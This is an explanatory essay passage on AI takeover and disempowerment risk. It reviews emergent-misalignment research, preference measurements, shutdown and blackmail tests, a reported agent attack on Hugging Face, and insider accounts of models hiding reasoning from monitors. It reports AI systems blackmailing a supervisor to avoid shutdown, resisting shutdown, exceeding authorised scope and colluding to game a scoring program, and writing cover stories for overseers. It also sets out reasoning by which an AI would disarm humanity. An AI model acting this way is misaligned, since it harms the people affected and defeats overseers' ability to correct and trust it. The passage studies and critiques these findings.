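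An AI that spared humanity would probably lose more from delay and danger than from leaving Earth its sunlight. It would start out on Earth, where the mines and factories are, and working around people might slow it down. If it expected to use the Sun's energy for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose it a billionth of the total, about twice as much as the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could lose far more to the danger from people. If leaving them free meant a 1% chance that they would build a rival that defeated it, the expected loss would be about 22 million times the loss of sunlight.

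An AI that cared slightly about people would have a strong reason to disarm them but little reason to kill them. It could stop them from building a rival by controlling their computers and chip factories, which would leave humanity alive but disempowered. People's safety would then depend on what exactly the AI cared about. An AI that cared about the survival of the species might be content with a few thousand people. Nobody knows whether training on human writing and human approval would produce even that much concern, but if it did, humanity could survive a badly misaligned AI.

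### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they depended on people to function.

People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also just by being necessary. A government that lets its people starve or stay ignorant loses workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to feed and educate them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

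In the economy, being needed protects people through wages. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because others are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and they can afford it because they are paid for their own work. If AI did the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

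AI could come to need humans less even if no one wants that to happen. A company that makes a person approve every decision will lose business to a faster competitor that lets AI decide. Students won't spend years learning a skill that they expect AI to have soon, so fewer people will have it and employers will need the AI more.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever, perhaps on government payments, while AIs make most decisions and command a growing share of resources. In the more severe outcome, "absolute disempowerment", AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy appears wealthy. The milder outcome could make it hard to see the severe one coming. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human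 workers more productive, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task.

A government funded by taxes on AI companies would likewise have less reason to listen to its citizens, and less reason to fear them if AI could also do the work of soldiers and officials. A cultural movement that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful an ideology could be and still survive. AIs that could write, spread and act on ideas would remove that limit.

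People might try to use one system to correct another, for example by passing laws to protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies profiting from AI would use some of their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They also think making each AI do what its owner intends isn't enough, because competition between owners could produce a result none of them wanted.

In this scenario, people would lose their protection because employers, governments and other institutions no longer needed their work. "No longer useful" describes the cause of this disaster better than it does in any story about a takeover, even though no machine ever decides that humanity is useless.

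Oil states are a partial test of the argument about governments. Political scientists have found that governments with large oil revenues tend to be less democratic, though they disagree about how much of this is due to the oil. Norway has remained a democracy, but it was already one when it found oil. If the comparison holds, it matters a great deal whether people secure political rights and a share of AI income before their labour loses its value.

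### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that every feedback loop in *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the problem worse. He points out that people interpret new technologies, form movements against them and fight over them, so trends can stall or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

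The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would resist and explain why resistance might fail. But Jedlička is right that they don't show that resistance would fail. The local opposition to American data centres is the kind of negative feedback he has in mind. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument also concerns competition, and a ban in one country may just move the work to another. Jedlička still expects serious conflict over AI, and thinks the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society before it exists.

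People might also use AI to defend themselves. If each citizen had a loyal and capable AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This would work best if the advisers were equally good for everyone and answered to their users instead of to the companies selling them. People would also need to have them while their votes and property still gave them some power.

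AIs can't legally own anything at present, which is another obstacle to the scenario. As long as that lasts, the income from AI belongs to people, although perhaps to very few of them. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems might come to own themselves in effect. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs legally own property. That might make AIs less likely to attack people, but it would also let them bid against people for land, which could speed up another kind of disempowerment.

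Nobody has measured how likely this is. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that complete disempowerment and extinction could be "more likely than not", but that estimate also covers a sudden takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can't afford to survive. Much of its proposed remedy is to make sure people's needs are met after AI has spread. That would address poverty, but people living on payments they have no power to defend would still be disempowered.

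Some people at AI companies may not want to resist rule by an AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks and can't say how common this view is, but she found that many people there considered it one of the better outcomes. She writes that they took the end of human work almost for granted and had hardly any satisfying answers about how people might remain useful to one another.

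## How do present systems treat human interests?

An AI that didn't need people might still spare them if it cared about them even slightly, so it matters how current systems treat human interests. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, but researchers have asked today's models what they think of humanity, made them choose whose lives to save, and staged situations in which a task conflicts with somebody's wishes. In July 2026 they also had a real break-in to investigate.

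### Models that call for the end of humanity

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for a program with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes others that called for human eradication or told users to electrocute themselves.

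Most of the model's answers stayed normal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions the team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. A misaligned answer could also be dangerous advice to one user rather than a threat to everyone.

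The flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. One explanation is that a model trained to provide flawed code without a good reason learns to act like an assistant who means harm, and then does so everywhere.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance or other subjects led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

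To find the cause, they used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity down into about 2.1 million features, and looked for ones that had become more active after the bad training. The feature that controlled the effect most strongly was one they call the "toxic persona". Boosting it made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made a malicious model behave normally. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the effect of the insecure code.

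Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models to find where such characters come from. They searched a million web documents, of the kind used in the first stage of training, for text linked to the features behind these characters, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If they are right, a model that calls for the end of humanity is largely imitating characters that people wrote.

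*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that this explanation relies on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, instead of simply promoting a bad one. In support of the explanation, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the relevant part of a model before any harmful training, which makes that part more likely to be a cause than a by-product. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each account rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods.

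### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o and 12 open models. It worked again on GPT-4o, but it worked consistently in only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In one test, they asked models to finish a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described making the person beg for their life and then shooting them.

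In the seven training runs that produced the misalignment, it appeared after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. A developer could usually avoid it by stopping training earlier, so Schreiber and Goldstein call it an avoidable result of too much training.

Domingues and colleagues tried 13 kinds of harmful training on eight open models and scored hostility to humanity separately from seven other faults, such as deception and discrimination. They used prompts that try to draw out each fault. If a model gives anti-human answers to a share $r_0$ of the prompts before the training and $r_1$ after it, its score is

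$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0}.$$

This is the share of the possible increase that happened, so a rise from 10% to 28% scores 0.2. In the table, the number before each B is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Anti-human answers | Average of all eight faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.462 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.354 | 0.306 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.244 | 0.197 |
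| Gemma-3-12B | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.066 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Models trained on good answers to the same requests scored close to zero, so the prompts alone don't explain these scores. Model size doesn't explain them either, which seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein. But training these eight models on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original questions. Insecure code may have this effect mainly in very large models, while other harmful data also affects small ones.

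The two newest models changed least, perhaps because developers have got better at making models robust. But two models are a small sample, and the harmful examples may hardly have affected Qwen3.8, which has an unusual design and could be only partly adjusted by the training method. Gemma-4 had a low anti-human score but still scored 0.425 for deception.

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers deliberately trained a model on harmful examples, which a company has no reason to do with a product. Wang and colleagues also studied the effect of rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks, which a company could do by accident. This didn't make the model broadly malicious, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. Of the results on emergent misalignment, this is the most worrying for ordinary development, and it involves no hostility to people.

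### Whose life a model would save

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value without asking them for opinions. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers put each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, then gave every outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$ so that the formula

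$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

came as close as possible to the model's choices. Here $\Phi$ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Two outcomes of equal value give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives about 84%.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, like those that keep Omohundro's driver burning fuel, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had valued highest in more than 60% of cases.

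Mazeika and colleagues compared how models weigh the lives of different groups by varying the number $N$ of people in each outcome and fitting a utility curve, $U(N)=a\ln N+b$, for each group. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

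An exchange rate of this kind is less exact than it sounds. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the number of lives saved adds the same amount, $a\ln 2$, so going from one life saved to two counts as much as going from one million to two million. It would be strange to plan a rescue on that basis, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o would plan one that way.

Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI power through coercion, which Mazeika and colleagues found reassuring. But larger models also tended to dislike futures in which their own preferences had changed, as Bostrom would expect. The researchers add that this finding doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

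### Whether those preferences mean anything

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of nationalities with GPT-4o. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that had one.

Both results can be right. GPT-4o might lean the same way whenever it is forced to choose between nationalities, even if it has no preference otherwise. That leaning could matter if the model ever had to make such a choice, but the ranking is poor evidence of how it would behave when it isn't forced to choose. The retest covered only nationalities, so we don't know whether the model's apparent preference for its own wellbeing would also disappear.

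Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for something it claims to prefer. They had seven models write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives in one country. In earlier choices, the model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models then compared the entries without knowing the prize.

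The results show that the models could do better work when something moved them to:

| What the researchers changed | How often the entry won |
|---|---|
| A prize the model had ranked high, against one it had ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well, against none | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. A model can apparently rank one nationality's lives above another's in a questionnaire yet work equally hard for both. The last figure means models did worse work when success would pay for something harmful. Developers had probably trained them to avoid such causes, so this is at least some evidence that training can make a model usefully reluctant.

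Writing a better essay is a mild test. It doesn't show whether a model would act on a preference about its own survival, or whether models larger than these seven would behave the same way.

### Blackmail and the off switch

In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. As Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat was aimed at stopping one person from shutting it down, which has little to do with whether people in general are useful.

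The blackmail scenario was contrived. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that it put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of meeting its goal, as the experimenters acknowledged in their supplementary material. The test therefore shows that a model can resort to blackmail but gives little evidence of how often one would in a real office.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the most thorough shutdown test that Thorstad discusses. They gave 13 leading models a series of mathematics problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time.

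The experimenters hadn't told the models to allow the shutdown, though, and the models still had a task to finish. Telling them to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the experimenters made clear that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4's resistance fell to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over all others.

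Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind removed the remaining resistance to shutdown in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. They got the same result by explaining that the models were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and nothing of them would remain.

If the models wanted to survive, that second explanation should have made matters worse. The result fits better with models that were trying to interpret their instructions and gave too much weight to finishing the task. Such models could still be dangerous, because an agent with an unfinished task has a reason to stay switched on. But clear instructions seem to help a great deal.

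Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the mathematics problems, and he doesn't think the test is much evidence of whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. This is reasonable because a model that cared about people would have a strong reason to stop in that case and no such reason in the test. But a 2% failure rate on an order that overrides everything else would still be a serious fault in a system running millions of copies.

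### What went wrong with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare such experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers were sure they were about to talk to another species. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right answers, and funding for the research collapsed.

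Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on whether AI systems scheme against people. Much of this research relies on striking anecdotes. In a widely repeated story about GPT-4, for example, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Critics also complain that many studies have no proper comparison. A model told both to finish its task and to shut down may waver between the two, which sounds sinister. But a model told to recommend one dessert may waver in the same way when it learns that another is better. Researchers could run both versions and check whether the shutdown version produces any behavior that the dessert version doesn't.

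Some later work has met this standard. Domingues and colleagues paired nearly all their harmfully trained models with a harmless counterpart, and Zhou and Ackerman concluded that the prizes had no effect only after showing that their models could write better.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison is a good reason not to read a character's lines as the model's own beliefs. Unlike an actor on stage, though, a model with access to a working email account could send a real blackmail letter while playing a character. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

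### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face also began in a test, but its victim was a real company. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* reports simply that they broke in to cheat.

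On either account, Hugging Face's staff and customers had an obvious interest in not being attacked, but 700 agents attacked them anyway. This is a case of the indifference that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, on a scale that people could contain. It could also have a more ordinary explanation. If training rewards agents heavily for high scores and much less for staying within limits, they may exceed those limits to raise their scores, and OpenAI's weak containment gave them the opportunity.

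METR's conclusion about the agents' motive is harder to check than the number of messages. Investigators can see what an agent did, but they have to infer why, partly from the reasoning it wrote down along the way. Summerfield and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not describe what produced the behaviour. In one experiment they discuss, models that had picked an answer because of a hint often didn't mention the hint.

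In September OpenAI shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The agents showed the same kind of fault in July. A model can exceed its authority without any intent to harm people, and the damage may be just as great.

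### What insiders say about the unreleased models

The people who spoke to Mills of Axios in November described worse problems in models that the public hasn't seen. They said the most advanced models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A few insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

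They gave two reasons for the change. As reinforcement learning makes models more capable, the models also get better at earning rewards by getting round safety rules. They also now write down less of their reasoning, and reading it had been one of the main ways of catching them doing this.

A model could learn to hide its reasoning without having any plan against people. Summerfield and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which developers watched models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, and the models apparently learned to leave the signs out. A model might learn to give a cover story in the same way, if training penalises bad-looking reasoning more reliably than bad behaviour. Hidden reasoning would make it harder to find out what a model is trying to do, whatever the cause.

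OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In these statements, neither company disputed the sources' account. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and IBTimes UK notes that the article includes no response from executives to that charge.

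The article draws on more than two dozen sources, a lot for a report of this kind, but it contains no test results and doesn't identify the people who spoke. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model hid its reasoning in one test out of ten or one out of ten thousand, or whether the tests had the faults that Summerfield and colleagues found in earlier ones. The most alarming quotation, that smarter models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", is one researcher's prediction about future systems.

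Hubinger's estimate of the risk from existing models is low. Companies also publish their own assessments in "system cards", the reports that accompany a release. A company that wants to sell a model has an interest in a favourable assessment, although the blackmail test caused a stir because Anthropic itself had described it in the system card for Claude 4. An assessment of a released model can't settle what stronger, unreleased models would do.

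### Whether any system has judged humanity useless

None of these experiments or incidents shows a system acting on a judgement that humanity is useless. The fine-tuned models that called for human eradication only produced text, after people had trained them on harmful examples. The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a company, but METR traced their behaviour to curiosity about a scoring program. Claude's blackmail and the shutdown tests involved a threat to the model or its task.

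Good evidence that an AI had judged humanity to be of no use would be a model that had no deliberately harmful training but worked against people even when this did nothing for its task. It would have to do so however the experimenters worded the instructions, and behave normally in a harmless version of the scenario. Nobody has reported such a result, although a model that hid its reasoning might conceal one.

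An AI system could still combine hostile words with careless actions. Vetter and colleagues found that boosting a single feature inside well-behaved models could make them give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. If ordinary training accidentally strengthened such a feature in an agent with real tools, the agent might act like a villain and harm people, even though it would only be imitating contempt for humanity.

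Researchers may be able to look for this without relying on what a model writes. Wang and colleagues could tell their malicious models from normal ones by how active the toxic persona feature was, and in some cases its activity revealed a problem before the models' answers did. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which only the companies have for unreleased models.
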